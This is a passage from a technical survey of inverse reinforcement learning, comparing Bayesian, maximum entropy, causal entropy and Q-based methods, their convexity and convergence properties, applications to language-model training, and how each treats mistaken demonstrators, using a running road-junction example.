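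The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling when each decision carries hardly any information about the reward. Even then, exp(2b), a constant factor that the notation omits, is about 2 × 10¹⁷ with these numbers. For ten states with R_max = 1, it exceeds 10¹⁷³. These are worst-case bounds, and actual walks can be much faster. In a 16-state MDP, Ramachandran and Amir found that the sampled rewards lay close to the true distribution, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

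### The average reward or the most probable one?

Averaging over a posterior with two peaks can give an estimate in the valley between them. If the 18 turns in the junction example had split 9 to 9, the posterior mean would be w = 0, which is less probable than either peak.

Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean because a single peak may poorly represent a posterior that has several. They also prove that a policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected return over the posterior. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its expected value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

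Choi and Kim answer with an example in which the mean leads to the wrong policy. Five states form a chain, and the discount factor is 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other action always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is to try to move right in every state. The learner sees the optimal action in all five states, knows the three middle rewards, and has to infer the other two.

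Choi and Kim centre bell-shaped priors with variance 1 on the true rewards and restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1. Under the posterior mean, the optimal action in the leftmost state is the one that returns there, which the demonstrator did not take. Under the MAP estimate, the optimal policy is the demonstrator's. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean gives the wrong action in two states, while the MAP estimate still gives the right action in every state.

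Restricting the rewards to between 0 and 1 explains much of this. A bell curve with variance 1 is nearly flat over that interval, so cutting it off there moves the prior means from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54. If the agent stays where it is when it tries to move off the end of the chain, moving right from the leftmost state is optimal only when the right-hand reward is at least 3.9 times the left-hand one. The prior means are far from that ratio, and five decisions from a demonstrator who might be making mistakes are too few to correct them.

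So the example doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's proof. Given that prior and that model of the demonstrator, returning to the left end is the better choice. But a learner that aims to reproduce the demonstrator's policy has good reason to prefer the MAP estimate. Finding it requires climbing the posterior again, which may stop at a lower local maximum. Choi and Kim accept this risk because in their experiments even the local maxima did better than the mean, generally because they lay among the rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal.

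### Searching over Q-values

The formula that turns Q into R also saves a lot of computation because it takes only one pass. Going from a reward to its Q\* requires solving a planning problem, which PolicyWalk may have to do thousands of times.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds a sampler, ValueWalk, on this difference. It proposes a table Q, computes the likelihood directly from it, and calculates the reward only to look up its prior probability. Because the prior is a density over rewards, the sampler also multiplies by a determinant that corrects for how the mapping from Q to rewards stretches volume, although omitting this made little difference in practice. The posterior's gradient takes little compute because the loop involves no planning, and ValueWalk uses it to propose distant but still probable samples. As a function of Q, the likelihood has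 no local maxima besides the global one, so any separate peaks in the posterior must come from the prior or the determinant. For large state spaces, however, ValueWalk replaces the table with an approximating function such as a neural network, and concavity in Q then no longer guarantees concavity in the function's parameters.

*IQ-Learn* (2021), by Garg and colleagues, makes the same move without sampling. A naive learner would search for a reward in an outer loop and, for each reward it tried, search for the best policy in an inner loop. IQ-Learn avoids this nested search. It uses the softer values mentioned above, in which

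V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b))

takes the place of the maximum. Garg and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one. They can therefore rewrite the whole problem in terms of a single Q-function, from which both the policy and the reward follow. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023), which extends the method to several agents, describes the resulting loss as convex in Q.

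A convex loss doesn't determine which reward the demonstrator had. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that IQ-Learn uses its penalty term to choose among the many rewards that produce the same behaviour. That choice depends on the designer's penalty, not on evidence about the demonstrator.

### Global convergence without convexity

In *Gradients can train reward models*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) aim to recover the reward itself, with a guarantee that isn't limited to linear rewards. They use soft values and assume that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). Economists have long studied the same model as dynamic discrete choice.

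The observed choices determine only the differences between Q-values within a state. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one number per state is missing. To supply it, Kang and colleagues assume that in every state the learner already knows the true reward of one "anchor action", a_s. They minimise the average of

−log P(a|s) + 1[a = a_s] · (r(s,a_s) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s,a_s))²

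where 1[a = a_s] is 1 for anchor actions and 0 otherwise. The logarithm fits the choices. The squared term, called the Bellman error, forces the anchor's Q-value to agree with its known reward.

In the junction example, suppose the anchors are going straight and the industrial street, each with a reward of 0. The data then give a reward of 0.22 for the riverside street and 1.39 for turning off. If the industrial street's reward is −1 instead, the results are −0.78 and 2.39. Both sets of rewards reproduce the 20 trips exactly, but they can lead to different predictions, whose accuracy depends on the anchor rewards. If the city builds a direct road to the riverside street, the first set predicts that the driver will choose it over the straight road 56% of the time, and the second predicts 31%.

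When transitions are random, the learner can't calculate E[V(s′)] from the one next state it observed. Using that single observation in the squared error inflates the error by γ² times the variance of V(s′), and because this variance depends on Q, the inflation shifts the minimum. The algorithm, GLADIUS, therefore trains a second function to predict the average of V(s′), uses it to subtract the variance, and alternates between updating the two functions. It doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities.

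The Bellman error is not convex in Q, so the convergence proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. A function f with minimum value f\* satisfies it if, for some c > 0,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ c·(f(x) − f\*) for every x

Under this condition, the slope can be zero only at a global minimum. The slope must also be steep wherever f is far above its minimum, so on a smooth function, each step of gradient descent reduces the gap between f and its minimum by at least a fixed fraction, provided the steps are small enough. The function x² + 3 sin²x satisfies the condition although it isn't convex. The condition is weaker than strong convexity. Kang calls it weaker than convexity, but x⁴ is convex and violates it because its slope shrinks too quickly near 0.

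A sum of two PL functions need not be PL. Kang explains that this sum is PL because its terms cover different directions, with the likelihood controlling the differences within each state and the Bellman error controlling the level, which the likelihood does not determine.

No single c can work for all Q-functions, however. The slope of the likelihood term is bounded, while its height grows without limit as the gaps between Q-values grow. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, the version of the same paper that they revised in June 2026, claim the inequality only within a region of finite size. Besides the assumptions about the demonstrator and the anchors, they require that:

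- the chosen family of functions contains the true Q\*;
- the region contains the starting point, every step of the algorithm and the minimum for the recorded data;
- within the region, small changes to the parameters can move the Q-values at all the sampled states independently of one another, and the same holds for the second function at its own data points.

The last requirement largely decides when the theorem applies. For linear models, the 2025 version required more data than parameters, while the revision requires at least as many parameters as there are Q-values to fit. This is because a model with fewer parameters can have a zero gradient even where some change to the Q-values would improve the fit. Having enough parameters to make such changes is also what removed the local maximum at the start of this section. The learner that got stuck in the junction example had one weight for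 four Q-values, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

A linear model that can move every Q-value independently can also violate the requirement that the region contain a minimum. If no state occurs twice in the data, the model can bring the probability of every recorded action arbitrarily close to 1 by widening the gaps between Q-values without limit, so there is no minimum at finite parameter values.

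The revision also changed the rates. In the 2025 version, the squared error in Q\* fell in proportion to 1/T after T iterations and to 1/√N with N samples. It now falls at best in proportion to 1/√T with iterations, but in proportion to 1/N with samples. Halving the unsquared error from stopping early therefore takes 16 times as many iterations, and halving that from limited data takes four times as many samples.

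Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a standard problem from economics, in which a manager decides in each period whether to maintain a bus engine or replace it. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and replacement has a fixed cost of 5. They compared GLADIUS with IQ-Learn, behavioural cloning (fitting the choices alone), and Rust's classic method, which they gave the exact transition probabilities and the form of the reward. The table shows the average percentage error in the estimated reward.

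| Recorded buses | Rust's method | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 114% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 113% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 119% | 46% |

IQ-Learn does not improve with a hundred times more data, as we would expect if its error comes from choosing among equivalent rewards and not from noise. GLADIUS also starts with an advantage, because there are only two actions and an anchor supplies the reward for one of them in every state.

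In a harder version, Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state. With all 100 variables and 1,000 buses, GLADIUS had an error of 11%, against 321% for IQ-Learn. The Q-function was a neural network with 101 numerical inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, which gives it about 1,150 parameters. The training data contain some 80,000 different states with two Q-values each. A network with so few parameters can't meet the theorem's requirement of independent movement, so the result is evidence that GLADIUS works beyond the conditions under which it has been proven to converge.

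## Does maximum entropy learning remove the local maxima?

For the 20 junction trips, the Boltzmann Q-value model has a false peak at w = −0.27. Ziebart and colleagues avoided such peaks in 2008 by changing the model of the demonstrator instead of the search. In apprenticeship learning, many mixtures of routes match the demonstrated feature expectations equally well. To choose one, they used the physicist Edwin Jaynes's 1957 principle of picking the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints.

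The entropy of a distribution P over paths ζ is

H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

It is highest when all paths are equally likely and zero when one path is certain. In the junction example, the constraint is an average feature of 0.1, and these distributions all satisfy it:

| Distribution | Straight on | Riverside | Industrial | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, starting from straight on | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.33 |
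| Projection, starting from industrial | 0% | 55% | 45% | 0.69 |
| The 20 recorded trips | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.94 |
| Maximum entropy (rounded) | 33% | 38% | 28% | 1.09 |

To find the last row, we attach a multiplier to each constraint and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. If f(ζ) is the vector of feature totals along the path and w the vector of multipliers, the result is log P(ζ) = w·f(ζ) + constant, or

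P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ζ))

and the sum covers every possible path. The multipliers act as reward weights, since w·f(ζ) is the total reward of the path. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely.

### Why there is only one peak

Suppose there are n recorded trips with average feature totals f̄. Their log-likelihood is

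L(w) = n·[w·f̄ − log Σ exp(w·f(ζ))]

The first term is linear in w. The second is a log-sum-exp of linear functions, which is convex by the Hölder inequality used for the Boltzmann model. L is therefore a linear function minus a convex one, which makes it concave, so every local maximum is global. The Boltzmann likelihood has the convex function Q\* in place of the linear term.

The gradient of L is n times the difference between the observed and the expected feature totals:

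∇L(w) = n·[f̄ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)]

At the maximum, the model's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, so apprenticeship learning's guarantee of equal return also applies to the model. The second derivative of the log-likelihood is −n times the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the model. The maximum is therefore unique unless some combination of features has the same total on every path, in which case the data cannot determine that combination's weight.

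For the 20 trips,

L(w) = 2w − 20 log(1 + 2 cosh w)

The maximum entropy model's only peak is near w = 0.15, where the log-likelihood is −21.82. At the Boltzmann model's false peak, w = −0.27, the slope is +5.6, so a learner that starts there moves up past zero.

Looking at the decisions one at a time shows where the false peak went. Under the maximum entropy model,

log P(turn off) = log(2 cosh w) − log(1 + 2 cosh w)
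log P(riverside at the fork) = w − log(2 cosh w)

The first line, which covers the 20 junction decisions, is not concave and still has two peaks, at w = 2.18 and w = −2.18. The convex term log(2 cosh w), the value of reaching the fork, has a plus sign in the first line and a minus sign in the second, so it cancels when we add the two decisions of a complete trip. The proof of concavity therefore needs complete trips. If the records ended at the turn-off and did not show which street the driver took, the term would not cancel and both peaks would remain.

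### Computing the gradient without listing the paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected feature totals in two passes. For deterministic outcomes, the steps are:

1. Set Z = 1 at the destination.
2. Working backwards, compute Z(s,a) = exp(reward of the step) × Z(next state) for every action, and Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a) for every state.
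3. Set the action probabilities to P(a|s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s).
4. Starting from the first state, work forwards and multiply these probabilities to find how often the model visits each state.
5. Add up the features, weighted by these frequencies.

At w = 0.15, the backward pass gives Z = 1.16 + 0.86 = 2.02 at the fork and 1 + 2.02 = 3.02 at the junction. The driver turns off with probability 2.02/3.02, or 67%, and then takes the riverside street with probability 1.16/2.02, or 57%. The forward pass multiplies these two probabilities to get 38% for the whole riverside route.

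Ziebart and colleagues saved time on a road network of more than 300,000 segments by summing only over a fixed class of reasonably good paths. The log-likelihood is still concave, because the log-sum-exp subtracted in it remains convex when taken over fewer linear functions.

Road networks contain loops, so the set of paths can be infinite, and Z may be infinite even if every reward is negative. Suppose a driver can go round either of two loops any number of times before continuing, and each loop has a reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n loops, each with weight exp(−0.5n), so their total weight is about 1.21ⁿ, which grows with n. Z is finite only if each loop's reward is below −log 2, or about −0.69. The reward weights that give a finite Z form a convex set, but a learner can leave it by taking too large a step.

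### A single peak can be a poor fit

At its maximum likelihood, the one-weight model predicts that the driver goes straight on in 33% of trips, but the driver did so in only 10%. The gradient is zero because the model's average feature value matches the driver's, and the feature does not record how often the driver goes straight. This is the best value of w, but no value of w fits the data well.

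A second feature that is 1 for going straight and 0 otherwise makes the fit exact. With w = 0.11 and a weight of v = −1.50 on the new feature, the model predicts 10%, 50% and 40%, and the log-likelihood rises to −18.87.

The Boltzmann model also fits the data exactly once it has a second weight, but with v = −2.09. The fitted rewards differ because the two models assign different values to the fork. Under the Boltzmann model the fork is worth as much as its better street, 0.11. Under maximum entropy it is worth log(2 cosh w), about 0.70, because having two ways to continue adds value. We can't tell from the 20 trips which model is right, but their predictions would differ if the city closed the industrial street. The Boltzmann model would still predict that the driver turns off 90% of the time, while the maximum entropy model would predict 83%.

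A concave function may also have no peak. If all 20 trips had gone along the river, L would keep rising towards zero as w grew, because no finite w makes that route certain. A penalty on large weights fixes this. Ziebart and colleagues used a learning algorithm with a similar effect. They cite Dudík and Schapire's proof that allowing for sampling error in the feature averages leads to a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

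### Label bias

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues objected to the Boltzmann model's non-convexity and also to its giving different probabilities to routes with equal rewards. Their three-route drawing corresponds to the junction example with w = 0, where all routes have equal rewards. The Boltzmann model gives the straight road a probability of 50% and the two streets 25% each, because it divides the probability evenly at each choice. The maximum entropy model gives each route one third.

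Researchers who label sequences of words knew this problem as label bias. In the Boltzmann model, a route competes only with the alternatives at each decision, not with routes that branched off earlier, so probabilities depend on the direction of travel. If the three roads in the junction example all meet at the destination, a driver making the return trip chooses among them in a single decision, and the Boltzmann model gives each road a probability of one third.

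Under the Boltzmann model, the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable. With w = 0.2, the riverside street has the highest reward, but the Boltzmann model gives it a probability of 33% and the straight road 45%. The maximum entropy model gives the riverside street 40% and the straight road 33%. It also predicted withheld taxi routes better than the models it was compared with in 2008.

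But counting whole routes makes the probabilities depend on how the map represents the streets. If w = 0 and the map lists the riverside street as two parallel lanes, there are now four routes. The maximum entropy model then raises the probability of turning off from two thirds to three quarters, even though the trip is the same for the driver. The Boltzmann model leaves it at one half. A driver who compares whole routes before leaving home behaves more like the maximum entropy model, and one who decides at each junction behaves more like the Boltzmann model.

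### Random outcomes

So far, each of the driver's actions has had only one possible outcome. Ziebart and colleagues limited their 2008 convexity claim to this case. In their 2009 paper, the condition is "Given the agent's expected feature counts". They state neither condition in the sentence where they compare their method with the older ones.

For random outcomes, the 2008 paper uses an approximation. It multiplies the weight of each path by the probabilities of its transitions:

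P(ζ) ≈ exp(w·f(ζ)) × (product of transition probabilities along ζ) / Z(w)

This formula assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour. The log-likelihood is still concave, because the transition probabilities are constants inside the log-sum-exp. But the formula makes lucky outcomes more probable than they are, as if the driver could influence them. The forward pass uses the true transition probabilities, so when outcomes are random, it no longer computes the exact gradient of this likelihood.

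Gleave and Toyer use an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis to show what can go wrong. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. Without discounting, the safe path has weight e and the shortcut has weight ½e + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the approximation predicts that the agent will take the shortcut one time in three, even though the shortcut's expected reward is −49.5.

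Ziebart and colleagues published what they called an exact treatment in 2009, but their formula is missing a logarithm. When outcomes are certain, it does not reduce to the recursion the same paper gives for that case. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) gives the corrected version.

The entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when making each one:

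H(π) = E[−Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Maximising this subject to the same feature constraints gives a policy defined by

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + E[V(s′)]
V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over actions. These are the soft values that IQ-Learn and GLADIUS also use. In the shortcut example, the agent now takes the risk with probability 10⁻²², because V enters as an expectation and the possible loss of 100 counts in full. When outcomes are certain, V(s) is log Z(s) and the model is the same as the one from 2008.

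This model, like the maximum entropy model, minimises the worst-case log-loss, where log-loss is the expected value of −log P for the driver's actual choices. In the junction example, the loss is 1.09 per trip for any driver whose average feature is 0.1. The 90/10 mixture would have an infinite loss for a driver who ever took the industrial street.

### Is the causal entropy problem convex?

Ziebart and colleagues say in 2010 that the problem is convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it "is not convex in general". They disagree because they use different variables. Ziebart and colleagues use the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, and the feature constraints are linear in these. Gleave and Toyer use the action probabilities in each state, and the constraints contain products of these. In the junction example, let p be the probability of turning off and q the probability of taking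 the riverside street at the fork. The constraint is then p(2q − 1) = 0.1. The points (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.55) satisfy it, but the point halfway between them gives 0.30, so the set of points that satisfy the constraint is not convex.

The search for w is convex either way. Learning means minimising the dual function

g(w) = max over π of [H(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ̂)]

where μ̂ contains the demonstrated feature averages. The bracket is linear in w for each policy, so g is convex for the same reason as the maximum margin objective. The function works out to g(w) = V(s₀) − w·μ̂, where s₀ is the starting state, and its gradient is the expected minus the observed feature totals.

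This convexity no longer holds when there are several agents whose policies are all unknown. Ziebart and colleagues then optimise one agent's policy at a time and accept that the result may not be the best.

### Convex only on average

Minimising g is not quite the same as maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions. By the recursion, the log-probability of one decision is

log π(a|s) = w·φ(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

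Adding these up over a trip gives

w·f(ζ) − V(s₀) + Σ (E[V(s′)] − V(s′ as it occurred))

The first two terms form a concave function. If outcomes are certain, the sum is zero, which is the cancellation seen in the junction example. If outcomes are random, the sum is zero only on average over many trips. V is convex in w, so the terms E[V(s′)] can destroy concavity in a finite sample. Gleave and Toyer note that removing the expectation is not valid for a finite set of demonstrations, but call it a reasonable approximation for a large one.

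To see the effect, suppose that the road past the turn-off is open on half of all days, and that the learner knows this. On other days, a driver who turns off has to take a detour worth 0. The value of turning off is then ½V, with V = log(2 cosh w). A trip on which the driver turns off and finds the road closed contributes

½V − log(1 + exp(½V))

This is −0.31 at w = −2, −0.53 at w = 0 and −0.31 at w = 2, so it isn't concave. On an open day, the fork decision contributes −V, which more than offsets the ½V. The convex terms cancel on average, but a small sample may contain too many closed days for them to cancel.

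Suppose the driver turns off on ten trips, finds the road closed on eight, and takes each street once on the other two. The likelihood of these choices has two peaks, at w = 0.49 and w = −0.49. The likelihood can therefore have more than one peak in the maximum entropy family, but in this example the dip between the peaks is only 0.004 deep, and eight or more closures in ten trips happen about 5% of the time.

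A different weakness of the convex objective g is that it may have no minimum. Suppose the road happens to be open on eight of the ten days, and the driver takes the riverside street seven times and the industrial street once. The average feature is 0.6, but no policy can average more than 0.5, because the road is open only half the time on average. The function g then falls without limit as w grows, so learning never converges. For the same data, the likelihood of the recorded choices has a single peak, at w = 1.6. The 2010 theorem excludes this case by requiring feature averages that some policy can achieve.

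Researchers disagree about which objective makes better use of limited data. In a 2008 footnote, Ziebart and colleagues say that removing the variance due to random outcomes uses finite data better but makes the log-likelihood non-convex. They fit it by alternating between running the learned policy to improve the feature averages and refitting the weights. In *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2024), Zeng, Hong and Garcia prefer the concave objective −g, which they call a surrogate likelihood. They argue that the recorded transitions may represent the true ones poorly when there are many states.

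Zeng and colleagues prove that, for any given reward, the surrogate is within

C/(1−γ) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of the true expected log-likelihood with probability at least 1 − δ, given N trips and rewards between 0 and C. With C = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, an error of at most 0.5 takes about 740 trips. The limit on rewards excludes the runaway weights of the road example. They also note that the ordinary likelihood is non-concave for some of the real data in Rust's study of bus engines, so the problem isn't confined to constructed examples.

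### Neural-network rewards

If the reward is a neural network r_θ with parameters θ, the gradient keeps its form. The learner averages the gradient of the reward over the demonstrations and subtracts its average over the model's own behaviour:

∇L(θ) = E_demonstrations[Σ ∇r_θ(s,a)] − E_model[Σ ∇r_θ(s,a)]

When outcomes are certain, the log-likelihood is still concave in the table of rewards, because a table is a linear reward with one feature per entry, but it is generally not concave in θ. Suppose the weight in the junction example is w = max(0, θ), the output of a common neural network unit. For any negative θ, both w and the gradient are 0, so a learner that starts at θ = −1 never moves, although θ = 0.15 would fit better. Gleave and Toyer add that non-linear rewards lose the maximum-entropy justification based on feature matching, but still appear to work well in practice.

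Planning is also more expensive in large problems, and the methods above solve a full planning problem before each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues avoid this inner loop by repeating two steps:

1. Improve the policy once under the current reward.
2. Compare a demonstrated path with a path sampled from the new policy, and change θ a little in the direction of the gradient above.

This works because each round of policy improvement multiplies the policy's error by at most γ, while the reward changes only slowly, so the policy stays close to the best one for the current reward. After K rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is at most proportional to 1/√K, plus an error from estimating the policy's values. Halving the length of the gradient can therefore take 16 times as many rounds.

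If the reward is linear, the surrogate is concave, so a gradient near zero means a global maximum. If the reward is a neural network, it means only a stationary point, which could be in the flat region from the example above. Zeng and colleagues expect that training would also reach the global maximum with very wide networks, which are almost linear in their parameters, but they leave the proof to future work.

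Their experiments give little sign of learning getting badly stuck in local maxima. With five demonstrations on each of five simulated robot tasks, the version whose reward depends on states and actions earned between 86% and 99% of the expert's score. These are averages over five runs, so they could hide an occasional bad run. They also used the reward learned by a version that depends only on the state to train a robot with disabled legs. It scored 188, compared with 320 for training on the true reward, so a reward that reproduces behaviour in one setting may still be wrong in another.

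### Learning rewards for language models

Since 2025, several groups have used the same gradient to train language models from example answers. Transitions in text generation are deterministic because each new word is added to the text so far, so the objective can't lose concavity through random transitions. But the reward is usually a large neural network, which can still make the objective non-concave.

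Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, model the probability of an answer a to a question q as

P(a|q) = π_ref(a|q) · exp(r(a,q)/β) / Z(q)

Here π_ref is the language model before training. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to π_ref, which is not what β does in the Boltzmann model. This is the maximum entropy model with π_ref in place of equal starting weights. Its log-likelihood is concave in the table of rewards r(a,q), and the gradient of the log-likelihood is the average reward gradient on expert answers minus the average on the model's answers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describe much the same two-level problem, in which the learner fits a reward while training a policy on it.

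In practice the learner never has the exact policy for its current reward, so it alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, and each update changes the target for the other. Cai and colleagues train a "critic", a language model that classifies answers as expert or generated, and reward the answering model when the critic labels its answers as expert. They found this unstable, because the critic does no better than chance on near-expert answers, which makes the reward noisy. In their final method, the critic compares an expert answer with a generated one and can label the pair a tie. It also keeps training on old answers, so that it can still detect earlier mistakes.

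On a set of mathematics problems, the smallest model reached 41.3% accuracy with this method, compared with 35.7% for direct training on the expert answers. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without the old answers, to 36.9% without the comparison of pairs, and to 39.4% when the critic and the answering model no longer shared weights. Each figure has a standard deviation of about two points, so the first two drops are probably real, but the third may be noise. The need for such additions shows that joint training can fail, but not whether the cause is a local maximum or the constantly shifting reward.

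Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, kept the size of the answering model fixed and varied the size of its judge, which acts as the critic. They paused the judge's training when it became too accurate, so that the answering model still got a useful signal. On a task combining arithmetic and code, after 4,000 steps the run with the largest judge (32 billion parameters) overtook models trained with an exact correctness check. This late improvement shows that the run had not stalled, but it doesn't prove that the problem is convex, and matching the exact check required a larger judge and longer training.

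Part of the problem can be kept convex. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes each response by eight features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. It adds their squares and pairwise products as further features, then fits a logistic classifier that separates expert responses from the model's own. Fitting the classifier is a convex problem for a fixed set of responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is the expert's. Training the language model on this reward is not convex, and the classifier needs refitting as the model's responses change.

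Wiliński and colleagues trained a model first directly on 4,000 expert responses and then on the learned reward. A separate judge model rated its responses above the original model's in 85.8% of the comparisons that had a winner, against 79.0% after the direct training alone. Training on the learned reward without the direct training gave 72.1%, so the result depended on the starting point.

Even the best possible classifier may learn the wrong reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text as good and all generated text as bad encourages the reward model to score style instead of reasoning. It instead labels generated reasoning by whether it reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples.

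## What does each method assume about a demonstrator who makes mistakes?

Even when a learner finds the global optimum, the reward it returns depends on how the method connects rewards to behaviour. If the demonstrations are sub-optimal, the cause matters. A slip is a random error that the demonstrator may not repeat. A bias is a systematic error, such as a short horizon or a false belief, that recurs in the same circumstances. Sometimes the demonstrator makes no error but acts for a reason that the learner's features leave out.

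All three can produce the same data. Suppose three different drivers each made the 20 trips in the junction example.

- The careless driver has w = 1 and meant to take the riverside street every day, but went the wrong way ten times.
- The misinformed driver also has w = 1, but wrongly believed on ten days that the riverside street was closed. On two of those days a radio report came before the junction, and the driver went straight on. On the other eight there was an old sign at the fork, and the driver took the industrial street.
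- The errand driver also likes the river, but on eight days wanted bread from the bakery on the industrial street, which was worth an extra 3. On two other days this driver was late, which made the straight road worth 2.

The careless and misinformed drivers should have taken the riverside street every day, while the errand driver made no mistakes. The three drivers' trips are identical, so the learner returns the same answer for each. The table shows the average true reward per trip if the learner then drives. It includes a case where the old sign misleads the misinformed driver on 12 of the 18 turns.

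| Who drives | Careless or misinformed, turns split 10 to 8 | Misinformed, turns split 6 to 12 | Errand driver, turns split 10 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Apprenticeship learning | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| The game version, told that the feature is good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum margin planning (equal losses) | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Maximum entropy, following the fitted policy | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.51 |
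| Maximum entropy or Boltzmann, planning for the fitted reward | 1 | −1 | 1 |

No method does best in every column. Methods that copy the demonstrator's averages keep the loss in performance caused by the mistakes, while methods that plan for a reward can remove that loss or increase it.

### Copying mistakes or correcting them

Apprenticeship learning does not need to assume anything about how the demonstrator makes mistakes. It guarantees that the learner will do almost as well as any demonstrator but, as Syed and Schapire point out, also "almost as badly". A learner that makes no mistakes of its own has to choose worse actions on purpose to lose as much as the demonstrator does. In the careless driver example, the learner goes straight on 90% of days and takes the better riverside street on only 10%, so it earns 0.1.

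One way to avoid this problem is to use Abbeel and Ng's option of having a person choose among the policies the algorithm finds as it runs. In the junction example, these include always taking the riverside street, which earns 1, but the person has to know that this policy is better.

Syed and Schapire build such knowledge into their game through its non-negative weights. With a single feature that is known to be good, the only possible weight is 1, so the value of the game is

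v* = max over ψ of μ(ψ) − μ_E = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The learner's return is at least the demonstrator's plus v*, minus a small error. The learner always takes the riverside street, even if the old sign misled the driver on most turns. With several features, v* is positive only if some mixture of policies beats the demonstrator on every feature.

One test compared the two methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method matched that rate, while the game version drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The projection method copied this, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second, while the game version drove at medium speed with no collisions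 or departures. The game version produced the same figures without any demonstrations, so the improvement in that test came from knowing the signs of the features, with no visible contribution from the demonstrator.

The guarantee depends on having all the relevant features. Without them, a learner can mistake correct behaviour for an error. The errand driver earns 1.5 per trip, but a learner that always takes the riverside street earns only 1.

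### Is the charge against maximum margin planning fair?

Maximum margin planning allows for sub-optimal behaviour through slack variables, and smoothed losses also reduce the penalty for near misses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit the 2006 paper on maximum margin planning with being the first to address such behaviour explicitly. Ziebart and colleagues were therefore unfair, if taken literally, when they wrote in 2009 that their method, unlike maximum margin planning, realistically allows for sub-optimal behaviour.

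The two methods even charge similar prices. Let g be the amount by which a demonstrated route falls short of the best route under w, and suppose there are K possible routes. The logarithm of a sum of K exponentials is never below the largest exponent and never more than log K above it. So the penalties for one demonstration satisfy

g ≤ maximum entropy penalty ≤ g + log K
g ≤ maximum margin penalty ≤ g + (largest loss)

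With three routes and a largest loss of 1, the two methods' penalties for the same trip never differ by more than log 3, or about 1.1. Both methods allow for large mistakes and penalize them roughly in proportion to their size.

Maximum margin planning has no model of how errors arise. Its slack variables are not probabilities, so the learner can't predict how often the driver will take the worse street. The hinge term also compares each trip only with the strongest competing route, whereas the maximum entropy penalty depends on every route. In the junction example with equal losses, this difference is enough to give a weight of zero.

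Ziebart and colleagues' narrower objection, about behaviour that no single reward makes clearly best, is more convincing. They say such behaviour is common when the demonstrator is imperfect or the planner "only captures a part of the relevant state-space", but how much trouble it causes depends on the loss. If the loss is the difference between the routes' features, the learned weight is positive for the 10–8 split and negative for the 6–12 split, and maximum margin planning earns the amount shown in the bottom row of the table.

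### What the probability models assume about slips

In the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing the worse of two actions are 1 to exp(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in their Q\* values. With β = 1, a driver chooses the worse action about once for every 2.7 correct choices when Δ is 1, and about once for every 20 when Δ is 3. The maximum entropy model applies the same rule to whole routes.

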